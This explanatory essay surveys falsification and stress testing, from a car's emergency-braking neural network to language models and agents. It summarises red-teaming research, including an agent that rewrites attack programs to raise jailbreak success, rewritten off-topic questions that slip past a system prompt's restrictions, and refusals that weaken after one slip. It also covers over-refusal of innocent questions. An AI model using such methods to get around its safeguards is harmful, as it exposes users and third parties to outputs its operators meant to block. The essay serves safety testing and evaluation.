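Searching over a range for each variable is unworkable when the input is a camera image. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values, a number with more than four million digits. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) addresses this problem for an automatic emergency braking system. It splits the system into its neural network and everything else, searches the two parts separately, and uses each search to narrow the other.

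In their simulation, a car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 40 miles per hour. Radar measures the distance within 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and a neural network that decides whether the image contains a car. The safety property, written in signal temporal logic (a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time), is

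G ¬(dist(t) ≤ 0)

G means "at all times", so the distance must never reach zero. The temporal-logic falsifier Breach computes a robustness value for each run, and a value below zero means a collision.

The method has five steps:

1. Replace the neural network with a perfect classifier. Only the starting speed and distance can now vary, so the falsifier can map which combinations are safe. The unsafe ones are failures that better perception wouldn't prevent.
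2. Replace it with a classifier that is always wrong, and draw the map again.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call this the region of uncertainty. Outside it, the classifier's answers make no difference to the outcome.
4. Test the real classifier alone, on images that match this region. The analyser varies three numbers instead of 1.8 million: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. It samples these evenly, generates the images, and interpolates between the results to predict where the classifier fails.
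5. Run the whole system on the images that fooled the classifier. If it crashes, the search has found a failure. Otherwise, the program updates the region and tries again.

Dreossi and colleagues sampled 1,000 images for each of two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. The map interpolated from these samples differed from the real classifier on 8.7% of 300 further images for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, so the researchers tried dim pictures with the car near the centre.

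| Starting speed and distance | Sideways position in the picture (0 = left, 1 = right) | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | 0.5 | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | 0.5 | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | 1.0 | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | 0.5 | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | 0.0 | 12.41 |

Moving the car to one side of the picture removed the collision at the same speed and distance, so the classifier's error was the cause. Three other candidates were harmless when the full system ran. The method also dismisses errors that don't matter. Inception-v3 missed a car 4.88 metres away, but the braking system relies on radar at that range. A test of the classifier alone would have counted the missed car as a failure.

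This narrowing limits which errors the analyser can find. Dreossi and colleagues chose the three numbers by hand and used one desert road as the background, so the analyser can't find errors that depend on rain or on the type of vehicle. The second step also assumes that the worst a classifier can do is be wrong every time. This seems reasonable for a yes-or-no detector that feeds a brake, but less obviously so for a more complex component, where a detection that flickers on and off might disrupt the planner more than a consistent miss.

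The first half of the method also applies to systems built around a language model. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language model that plans a robot's movements with a scripted planner, using 75 matched pairs of runs. The script succeeded in 48 runs and the language model in 33. The two planners had the same outcome in all 60 pairs with physical faults or no fault. In the other 15 pairs, the test corrupted the planner's output, and the script succeeded in all 15 while the language model succeeded in none. Testers looking for weaknesses specific to this language model would therefore do better to search among corruptions of the planner's output than among physical faults.

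The always-wrong half is harder to apply to language models. A worst-case model can write anything and call any tool it has access to, so almost every task falls inside the region of uncertainty. Only the model's permissions can then narrow that region. For example, a model that can't send email can't leak a file by email, whatever its input.

### How text and tools differ from traffic

Text is discrete, so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts the way a steering angle can. This alone adds at most a little computation to the search, because several driving methods never needed continuous inputs. Lee and colleagues' tree search picked whole-number seeds, and some of the reinforcement learning methods that Corso and colleagues survey work only with a finite list of disturbances.

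The lack of a natural distance between texts is a bigger problem, mainly for measuring coverage, which is how thoroughly a set of tests fills the space. Corso and colleagues describe two coverage measures. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. Star discrepancy compares the share of tests in each part of the space with that part's share of the volume, so a region with 10% of the volume and 2% of the tests counts as neglected. Neither measure applies directly to messages, which have no natural distance or volume.

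Language-model testers often use embeddings instead, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Embeddings help a search avoid repeating itself. But an empty region among them may correspond to no text that anyone could write, and two texts with similar embeddings can draw very different replies. The coverage measures used in driving therefore fail for open-ended text, although the search can continue without them.

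Text also has no fixed length. Driving searches usually fix the number of time steps in advance, but Corso and colleagues describe a two-layer method in which an outer loop chooses the length and an inner loop searches for the worst disturbance of that length. The same method would work for messages, up to the model's input limit, but it would take a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens, and each additional token multiplies that number by 100,000.

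Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a text, which is a problem for a search that makes small changes to a near miss. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, found that adding a one-sentence constraint to planning problems consistently halved the performance of four reasoning models. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) makes strong LLM planners fail by changing only the vocabulary of a planning problem. The problem itself stays the same, and a conventional symbolic solver gives the same answer whatever the names are.

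Interpolating between samples, as the perception analyser does, is therefore unreliable for text. It isn't entirely reliable for images either, since Dreossi and colleagues found one isolated miss surrounded by correct answers. A search that runs every candidate and scores the result still works, but each trial provides less information. Each new wording may also need a new correct answer. For this reason, *ProbeLLM* (2026), a tree search for ordinary mistakes, stores a verified answer with every question it writes.

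Physics rules out far fewer test inputs for language models than for automated driving. A pedestrian can't cross four lanes in a tenth of a second, but a user can type any string that fits in the input box. Almost any message could occur, so a message's realism depends on how probable it is.

Tools and web pages add inputs that depend on what the model does. An agent chooses which page to open, so the tester can't prepare the page without knowing the choice. Driving simulators already handle the equivalent problem by computing a new camera image when the car brakes. The driving formulation still applies if a simulator can respond to every tool call the model might make. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides such a simulator for a library of 30 programming interfaces, each with adjustable error rates that imitate real failures. Simulating the open web would take far more work,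 and any simulator of it will be incomplete.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) makes the tool problem manageable by allowing only three types of corruption in four places where an agent receives information. All twelve combinations keep the task valid, which guards against the language-model version of a false rejection. Performance depended more on where the corruption entered than on its type, so a tester with a small budget should probably cover more places before adding more types of corruption. But the framework tests each combination separately, so it would miss a failure that occurs only with two corruptions at once.

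The last difference is that a program can write new attack strategies as well as set values inside an existing one. In the braking example, the search could make the picture darker but couldn't add fog, because fog wasn't one of the three numbers it could change. A language model used as the searcher isn't limited to a fixed set of parameters. Nobody can list in advance every strategy it might try, so nobody can claim that the search has covered them all.

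### Testing a language-model driver with 240 prompts

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing (AST) to a language model but kept the search space as small as a driving engineer would. The model drives a car on a simulated highway. It receives a description of its car and nearby vehicles and chooses one of five actions: change lanes left or right, accelerate, decelerate, or carry on.

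The adversary freezes the traffic at one moment and edits the prompt step by step. It has nine actions. Two set the driving style to conservative or aggressive, four hide one type of sensor data each (position, speed, acceleration or lane), and the remaining three remove the worked examples, add sensor noise and shuffle the order of the details. The adversary picks one driving style and must leave at least one type of sensor data visible. This gives

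2 styles × 2³ combinations of the last three edits × (2⁴ − 1) sets of visible data = 240 prompt settings

The adversary can reach the same setting by different routes. An appendix to *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* gives a total of 17,320 routes, but its formula includes some that hide all four types of data. Excluding those leaves 12,232.

Chakraborty and colleagues deliberately left out text that an attacker plants, for example in an email. They compare planted text to steering other cars into a crash, because both change the world itself, while the researchers' edits change only the model's view of it.

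At each new setting, the model answers N = 5 times. If C_a is the number of times it chose action a, the three measures of undesirability are:

- entropy, H = −η Σ (C_a/N) log(C_a/N)
- action diversity, D = η Π (1 − C_a/N)
- loss, L = the average simulator reward for the chosen actions, with its sign reversed

The sum and the product run over the five actions, and η scales each result to between 0 and 1. H and D measure how much the model's answers vary. If four of the five answers agree, H is 0.31 and D is 0.48. L measures how badly the chosen actions turn out in a simulator that rewards speed and penalises collisions. H and D can miss dangerous behaviour, because a model that accelerates into a lorry in all five answers scores zero on both.

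The adversary's reward for each edit is the resulting increase in undesirability. These increases add up to the undesirability of the final setting, so the search looks for the worst prompt. The reward has no likelihood term, so it penalizes the loss of a reliable sensor no more than the loss of an unreliable one. Despite its name, the method is therefore falsification rather than most-likely failure analysis.

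Chakraborty and colleagues built trees for 20 traffic scenes. One version of the search covered the whole space, and two others visited about 60 settings each, one going deeper into the tree than the other. For searches that used entropy, the table gives the share of visited settings in which the five answers included at least three different actions.

| Model | Whole space | 60 settings, deep | 60 settings, shallow |
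|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24% | 18% | 27% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search can stand in for a full one. The table does support using a quarter of the settings to estimate how unstable a model is. It doesn't show that tree search is good at finding the unstable settings, since 60 settings picked at random would on average have the same share as the whole space. (A later version of the paper adds two random-search baselines to compare the methods directly.)

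Because the search space is small, testers can see how the edits interact. In one Llama scene, hiding the lane data raised action diversity from 0 to 0.94 in one setting and lowered it from 0.87 to 0 in another. A tester who tried each edit separately would have missed at least one of these effects.

Arguably, 48 of the 240 settings are unfair, because the prompt contains neither positions nor lanes and the model can't locate any other car. Braking might be sensible in that case, but wavering is hardly a defect of this particular model. The links from wavering to crashes are also weak. When Chakraborty and colleagues used the trees to choose prompts for Qwen in ten new drives, they could influence its behaviour but struggled to cause crashes consistently. They suspect that the new traffic differed too much from the 20 scenes they had analysed.

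They also acknowledge that the range of phrasings comes from "a researcher's imagination". *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) reduces this limitation by having a second language model write the perturbations and using a tree search to select which ones to develop further.

### Searching over attack programs

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) removes most of the remaining limits by letting the search cover any program a coding agent could write. Its method, AutoRISE, gives the agent a program that generates attacks on language models. The agent edits the program, a fixed test harness runs it and scores the results, and the agent keeps the edit if the score improves. Success makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards variety and breadth.

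The most useful experiment restricted what the agent could edit. Its three versions all started from the same nine attack techniques and ran for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. Three language-model judges decided by majority vote whether each attack had succeeded.

| What the agent could change | Mean success rate, rounds 18 to 30 | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% | 55% |
| Settings, plus new attack templates | 64% | 83% |
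| Any part of the program | 79% | 85% |

The search in the first row, which levelled off early, is closest to a driving search because it varies numbers within a structure that people designed. When the search could also add templates, its best round was almost as good as the best round with full freedom. It couldn't sustain that result because each new template produced fresh attacks for only a round or two. The experiment covers only one target, so the gaps may differ in size for others.

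A longer run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini is stronger evidence against a fixed search space. The nine starting techniques stalled at a success rate of 1–2%. Two techniques that the agent added during the run then produced 97% of all successful attacks. A tester who had covered every setting of the original nine would have found almost no failures in either model. Gautam and colleagues call the additions inventions, which may overstate the agent's originality, because its instructions included hints about techniques for strong models. However, a search that could only adjust numbers could not have used those hints.

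AutoRISE's results reveal little about what it hasn't found. Its reported coverage of eight categories of harm describes the kinds of bad reply it obtained, not the share of possible attacks it tried. Chakraborty and colleagues can make a much stronger claim about their 20 scenes because they tried essentially every setting. The costs are similar. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that covering the 240 settings in all 20 scenes would cost about $95 with Claude Sonnet 4, while the two main AutoRISE runs cost $116.

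Bounded search suits failures that engineers can already describe, such as a lost sensor or a tool that times out, and for these it can justify a claim that testing is complete. The number of samples it needs grows quickly with the number of parameters. A thousand samples give about ten levels for each of Dreossi and colleagues' three parameters, but the same spacing with ten parameters would take ten billion. Open-ended search is better suited to finding failures that nobody has described. Once it finds a new kind of failure, testers can turn the failure's main features into parameters and cover them systematically with bounded search. Neither method tests failures that the testers didn't describe and the program didn't generate, and neither estimates how many there are.

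## Which inputs belong to normal use

A search can try inputs that nobody would send. To judge which failures matter, engineers need to describe normal use, which they can do in several ways. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, so each condition is either inside or outside it. The input distribution gives the probability of each input in actual use. The test set is a finite list of inputs that engineers choose to represent normal use.

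A delivery van's ODD might include heavy rain. Heavy rain might make up 2% of the van's driving hours but half of its test runs, because engineers expect trouble there. If the van fails in one of every 1,000 runs in heavy rain and never otherwise, it fails in one of every 2,000 test runs but only one of every 50,000 runs on the road. Anyone who reads the test result as a road failure rate would overestimate that rate by a factor of 25.

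### Exposure data and disturbance models

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain each other. For example, a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. Experts can usually write down the ranges, but the links between parameters are much harder to specify in advance, especially those involving weather.

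Engineers disagree on whether probabilities belong in the ODD. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) calls a careful description of the input probabilities a key requirement for defining an ODD. Christensen and colleagues merge repeated observations and keep the counts only as records, so a condition that occurred once shapes their ODD as much as one that occurred ten thousand times. Keeping probabilities separate from the ODD seems cleaner, since a system has to handle a permitted condition however rare it is.

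Setting a reliability target requires probabilities. Pai's example is an aircraft system that uses a camera and a neural network to spot "No Entry" signs during taxiing. The safety assessment limits the probability of a failure caused by missed signs to 0.0004 per flight. It then halves this to 0.0002 for the detector, assuming that an aircraft meets two signs on an average four-hour flight. At an airport with eight signs along the route, the same calculation would give 0.00005. The number of signs per flight is exposure data, meaning data on how often the system meets a condition. Car fleets can collect such data for common conditions, for example by counting the hours they drive in rain.

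A disturbance model, which gives the probabilities of what other road users and sensors do, involves more guesswork. For example, the zero-centred normal distribution in the pedestrian crossing experiment makes a pedestrian as likely to veer towards the car as away from it, although pedestrians who have seen a car usually try to avoid it.

The width of the distribution matters too. If a pedestrian's sideways acceleration has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², it exceeds 3 m/s² in a given direction in 0.13% of time steps. If the standard deviation is 2 m/s², it does so in 6.7% of time steps, about fifty times as often. A collision that requires three such steps in a row, each independent of the others, becomes more than 100,000 times as probable. Recordings of ordinary walking contain few accelerations this large, so they give little help in choosing between the two widths.

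Zero-centred sensor noise also tends to cancel out over time, while real perception errors often persist. AlexNet, for example, had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road, and a classifier with such a blind spot could easily miss the same car in frame after frame.

For a language model, exposure data would be something like the share of conversations that are about medication. A disturbance model would give the probability that a user sends a particular message after a particular conversation. Whether a general-purpose model has an equivalent of an ODD is more contentious.

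### Khlaaf's case for an operational envelope

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general models have no defined operational envelope and that this makes their risk intractable to assess. In system safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines the probability of the hazard with the severity of the harm, both of which depend on the application. A wrong drug dose in a model's output could kill a patient in a hospital but would be harmless in a short story. A model with no stated application therefore carries the risks of every possible application, and nobody can list them all. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify particular aircraft designs against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

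She proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. Assessors describe the use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data. They work through the combinations, list the hazards, rate the probability and severity of each, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that could miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data under-represents some groups.

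Khlaaf also objects to calling work like that of Perez et al. and Ganguli et al. "red-teaming". She thinks it is closer to boundary or stress testing, which tries inputs at the limits of what a system should handle and so requires someone to have defined those limits.

Khlaaf's scheme describes the permitted conditions but does not give their probabilities. She says that estimating likelihood is outside the paper's scope and expects it to require new techniques. Even a complete assessment would therefore not provide the probabilities p(x) that a search needs to rank failures.

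Companies that sell general models can reply that they sell them for open-ended use. People want one assistant to help with a lease, a rash and a birthday poem, and a developer who had to assess every use beforehand could never release it. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in February 2026, so assessing those ten would have left 81% of the traffic unassessed.

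This reply explains why developers don't state an envelope, but it doesn't make the risk easier to assess. A developer could still assess the uses where mistakes do the most harm and say publicly that it hasn't assessed the rest. The reply is also unconvincing for a company that builds a single product on a general model, because that company knows what its product is for.

### What usage studies measure

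Developers who can't write down normal use in advance might be able to measure it. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. Automatic classifiers gave each conversation a topic and an intent, with about 300 possible pairs. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour, while work and career ranked first on desktops during office hours. The study compares topics by rank rather than probability, and it excludes enterprise accounts.

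The length of the sampling period also matters. Anthropic (2026) sampled Claude conversations from 5 to 12 February for its March Economic Index report, but sampled every day for the June edition (Anthropic, 2026) and found that usage varied widely. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A test set weighted by May's traffic would badly under-represent tax requests near the deadline.

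Company reports usually publish only summaries, so outsiders can't regroup the data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, instead collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, containing 202,590 conversations. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country, but the participants were paid online workers, two-thirds of them men, so these shares don't describe any country as a whole. They also show that broad categories can hide differences between questions. OpenAI's category "Practical Guidance" doesn't separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice, although wrong answers to the two would do very different harm.

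Public collections have their own biases. WildChat comes from a third-party chatbot service whose users know that others will see their conversations. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), writing made up 53.70% of the Australian conversations in WildChat in November 2023. It made up 21.5% in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donated histories, though differences in year and country probably explain part of that gap. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared WildChat with histories donated by 300 users in the US and Europe. The donated conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat. A tester who used WildChat as the input distribution would therefore give too little weight to failures that occur only in long conversations.

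None of these studies provides the p(x) that a search needs. They report only the shares of topics, purposes or intents, and a single topic such as "health" covers a vast number of different messages. *ASTPrompter* used perplexity as a stand-in for the missing probabilities. The studies also provide little information about rare inputs. A type of request that occurs once in ten million conversations would appear about four times in the Copilot sample, where it would be counted under a broad category, and probably not at all in the 202,590 donated conversations.

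### Drawing a boundary from data

Christensen and colleagues derive an ODD from records of conditions that belong in it and conditions that don't. Each recorded condition xᵢ that belongs becomes an anchor with a bell-shaped affinity αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinities combine as

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

and a new condition x lies inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and x has an affinity of 0.6 to one anchor and 0.5 to another. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so x is inside. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the program shrinks the bell that contributes most and repeats until the score is low enough.

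A bank could try the same with embeddings of its past chats. But as with coverage measures, distance between embeddings is a poor guide to how a model will respond, so a permitted question and a forbidden one may have similar embeddings. Logs also record what people asked, which may differ from what the bank wants to allow. If students have used the bot for homework, the method will include homework in the ODD unless someone labels those chats as outside it. Driving records have a similar problem because they include people who speed.

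### Guaranteeing that answers stay in the domain

The boundary can also be set on outputs instead of inputs. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) let users type anything but cap the probability of any given off-topic answer. Their algorithm, VALID, combines a capable general model L with a small guide model G trained only on text from the domain.

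1. L writes an answer y, of N tokens, to the prompt x.
2. The program calculates L(y | x), the probability that L gave to this answer, and G(y), the probability that G gives it without seeing the prompt.
3. The program releases the answer if log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the deployer chooses.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

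The combined system M satisfies, for every possible prompt x,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The system can return an answer only if L's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times G's, and it makes at most T attempts. G never sees the prompt, so the user can't influence G(y), and the limit also holds for attackers' prompts.

For example, let k = 5, T = 1 and N = 20. If G gives the tokens of an off-topic answer an average probability of 1 in 1,024, the limit is 2^100 × 2^−200, or about 10^−30. If the average is 1 in 16, as for a medical answer, the limit is above 1 and so has no effect.

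Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the general model. The model scored 73.4% without restrictions, 66.7% when the probability of each off-topic answer in the test set was limited to 10^−5, and 47.7% when the limit was 10^−10.

The guarantee is weaker than it may look because it limits the probability of each off-topic answer separately, not their total probability. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10^−9 for a deployer who handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. If 1,000 different off-topic answers each have a probability of 10^−9, their total probability is 10^−6, which means about 315 off-topic answers a year. Most answers have much tighter limits than the worst one, so the real number would probably be far lower. But the number of possible off-topic answers is enormous, and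 Emde and colleagues say that computing a limit on their total probability is intractable.

G also evaluates the answer without its context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax-advice system for which "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax reports. The system might release the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower.

### OffTopicEval

A simpler approach is to tell a model in its system prompt which requests to refuse. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, each with one purpose, and gave each assistant 50 questions that it should answer. They also gave it 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, first as they were and then in a disguised form that another model had rewritten to look relevant. The overall score is

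2AR / (A + R)

where A is the share of in-domain questions accepted and R is the average refusal rate for plain and disguised off-topic questions. The results below are for English.

| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
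| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |

Companies have since replaced several of these models, so the scores are more useful for comparing types of failure than for judging current products. Most of the models in the table recognised an obviously unrelated question fairly easily, but disguising the question made a large difference for four of the six.

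One mistake also made further mistakes more likely. Lei and colleagues gave an HR assistant a disguised off-topic question that it was likely to answer, then asked it another off-topic question. With Llama-3.3, the refusal rate for the second question fell from 99.60% to 52.99% when it was plain and from 68.92% to 2.79% when it was disguised. The HR assistant had been unusually resistant to disguised questions, since the same model refused only 4.21% of them on average across all 21 assistants. A boundary test that uses only single messages will miss this effect.

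Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each user message raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4.21% to 85.43%, and the model still accepted 98.29% of legitimate questions. The same reminder cut Gemma-3 27B's acceptance rate for legitimate questions from 73.71% to 37.14%. A developer therefore has to test such a fix on each model.

### A bank bot, a chat assistant and an agent

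How useful the ODD, the input distribution and the test set are depends heavily on the deployment.

| System | Permitted conditions | Input probabilities | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank support bot | The bank's written policy | The bank's own chat logs | Customer questions, with off-topic and borderline ones added |
| General chat assistant | Almost anything the provider's rules allow | The provider's logs, which outsiders see mostly as summaries | Samples from many topics, with gaps nobody can list |
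| Agent with tools | States of the world in which it may act | Partly a result of the agent's own actions | Simulated environments that respond to the agent |

The bank's bot is the closest case to automated driving, because the bank can write down what the bot is for and count what customers ask. But the bank can't stop customers from asking for a recipe the way an operator can keep a car off snowy roads. The boundary of the bot's normal use therefore has to include how it responds to off-topic messages.

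The bank example also shows why interpreting a test score requires knowing the input distribution. Suppose 95% of the bank's messages are about banking, 4.9% are plainly off-topic and 0.1% are disguised. With the rates in the table above, Mistral would handle 25.5% of messages wrongly, nearly all of them legitimate questions that it refuses. Llama-3.3 would handle 1.9% wrongly, even though its benchmark score is 26 points lower. The bank might still prefer Mistral if answering a disguised request does far more harm than turning a customer away, but it can't determine that from the benchmark score. Real customers will also ask borderline questions, such as how their savings interest is taxed. The benchmark leaves these out because Lei and colleagues kept only in-domain questions on which all three annotators agreed.

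The permitted set for the general assistant excludes little, so normal use has to be defined mostly by the input distribution. Only the provider has the logs needed to estimate that distribution. Khlaaf's assessments are still possible for particular uses, such as medical advice, if someone decides which uses to assess first.

An agent's inputs depend on its earlier actions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define its ODD as a certified subset of the world states it can reach. The definition covers physical surroundings, sensors, permissions and social rules. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that part of the plan. The corridor to another is dim but within the ODD if the robot stays below a speed limit. The system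 has to make these checks during the task because nobody knew about the closed room when the robot received its instructions.

This definition gives an agent a usable set of permitted conditions, but the distribution of inputs it receives still depends on its behaviour. Suppose one web page in 1,000 contains text that confuses the model. An agent that opens one page per task encounters such text in 0.1% of tasks, and one that opens ten encounters it in about 1%. A simulator that responds to each tool call avoids part of this problem, because the agent's choices then determine how often it encounters such text.

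### Drift and users who adapt

Input distributions also change over time. Between January and September 2025, programming became less common on Copilot relative to other topics, while society, culture and history became more common. Costa-Gomes and colleagues summarise OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, which found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months.

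Some of this drift comes from new users and some from existing users who change their habits. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella separated the two by comparing the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which these users mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. A test set based on how people use a chatbot in their first weeks would therefore misrepresent how the same people use it a year or two later.

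The model also influences what users write. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which a user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after GPT-4o's release. If a developer changes how often a model suggests a next step, users' next messages change too. Pedestrians may similarly learn that driverless cars stop for them, but the cars don't suggest where to walk.

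Logs from an old model can therefore give the wrong input probabilities for its replacement. They remain useful where users have similar conversations with both models, but they contain no data on conversations that would occur only with the new one. A developer can first release the new model to a small group and record what those users write, but by then the model is already in use.

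## Natural triggers, foreseeable misuse and deliberate attacks

Usage records are a poor guide to what an attacker will send to a system, because an attacker may choose an input that nobody normally sends. Testers therefore need to consider who or what produces a failing input. A natural trigger arises in ordinary use. Foreseeable misuse comes from someone who means no harm but uses the system in a way its maker didn't intend. A deliberate attack comes from someone who wants the system to fail.

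| Kind of input | Driving | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural trigger | Low sun hides a stop sign from the camera | A harmless question draws a harmful answer |
| Foreseeable misuse | A driver switches on a highway function in a town | A patient asks an appointment-booking bot for a drug dose |
| Deliberate attack | Someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that cars misread it | Someone words a request to get around the model's refusals |

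### The scope of ISO 21448

The car industry draws similar distinctions in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in a system's specification or performance that can cause a hazard even when nothing is broken. A triggering condition is something in a scenario that activates the gap. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes on a highway. The system's poor classification is the insufficiency, and whatever led it to mistake the sign is the triggering condition.

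The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Direct misuse can trigger the hazard, as when a driver uses a highway function in a town and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes a hazard harder to control or an accident worse. For example, a driver who falls asleep doesn't cause the car to steer wrongly, but can't correct it either. Similarly, a lawyer who files a language model's citations without checking them doesn't cause the errors in them, but fails to catch them.

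ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Its table of related standards lists a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for attacks on security vulnerabilities but has no row for feature abuse. This omission probably matters little for cars, but it would be a large gap for language models. Someone who asks a chatbot for bomb instructions in plain words is abusing it without exploiting any technical vulnerability, and developers spend much of their safety effort on such requests.

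### Sun glare and a doctored sign

Suppose a car drives through a stop sign because the sun is low behind the sign. Engineers can calculate how often the sun will be in that position. If it is there for 20 minutes on 60 evenings a year, that is 20 hours, or about 0.2% of the year.

Recorded data can also reveal natural triggers that nobody listed. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) studied why lidar misses objects. Experts first proposed causes such as occlusion and reflection, and the researchers estimated from recordings how often each combination led to a miss. They then flagged new scenes that were improbable under the resulting model and asked experts what causes it had left out, and traffic density was one candidate. The method relies on frequencies in past recordings, which is reasonable as long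 as the traffic doesn't change much.

Now suppose the car misses the sign because someone has put stickers on it. Past recordings can't show how often this will happen, since it may never have happened before and could happen every day once someone publishes a working design. The repair may be the same in both cases, for example checking the camera against a map of known signs. But an attacker, unlike the sun, will respond to the repair by looking for another weakness. This is why ISO (2021) gives keeping up with "evolving attack methods" as one aim of ISO/SAE 21434.

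Developers of automated driving could treat safety and security separately partly because attacking a car takes effort. An attacker has to reach a road sign or break into the car's electronics, and the people inside the car don't want it to crash. But anyone with an account can attack a language model through the same text box that other people use for homework. The user may also want the model to fail, because the harm will fall on someone else.

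### How red-teaming mixes the three

Most automated red-teaming does not make this separation. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) used one search method to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), false statements and other strange behaviour. The method succeeded on every request in a subset of a standard set of harmful requests and produced false statements 85% of the time. An attacker would have to look for the jailbreaks, while an ordinary user could run into a false statement by accident. In Shapira's *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email and file access, under benign and adversarial conditions.

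Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from hostile people. Under these definitions, a jailbreak that produces bomb instructions concerns both, since a hostile person manipulates the system, which then endangers others. Khlaaf allows for this by treating a threat as one type of hazard, so that a safety assessment can include a security analysis. For language models, this seems more workable than two separate standards.

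Some prompts are hard to classify as natural triggers, foreseeable misuse or deliberate attacks. Nearly everyone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix wants to avoid poisoning themselves, but a few people may want to poison someone else. Both groups send the same text, so a tester can't classify it without assuming something about the sender. The model can also fail in two opposite ways, by refusing to answer or by giving too much detail. If 9,999 of 10,000 people who ask are innocent, a refusal fails almost all of them, while an overly detailed answer helps one poisoner. A search that looks only for harmful answers would miss the refusals.

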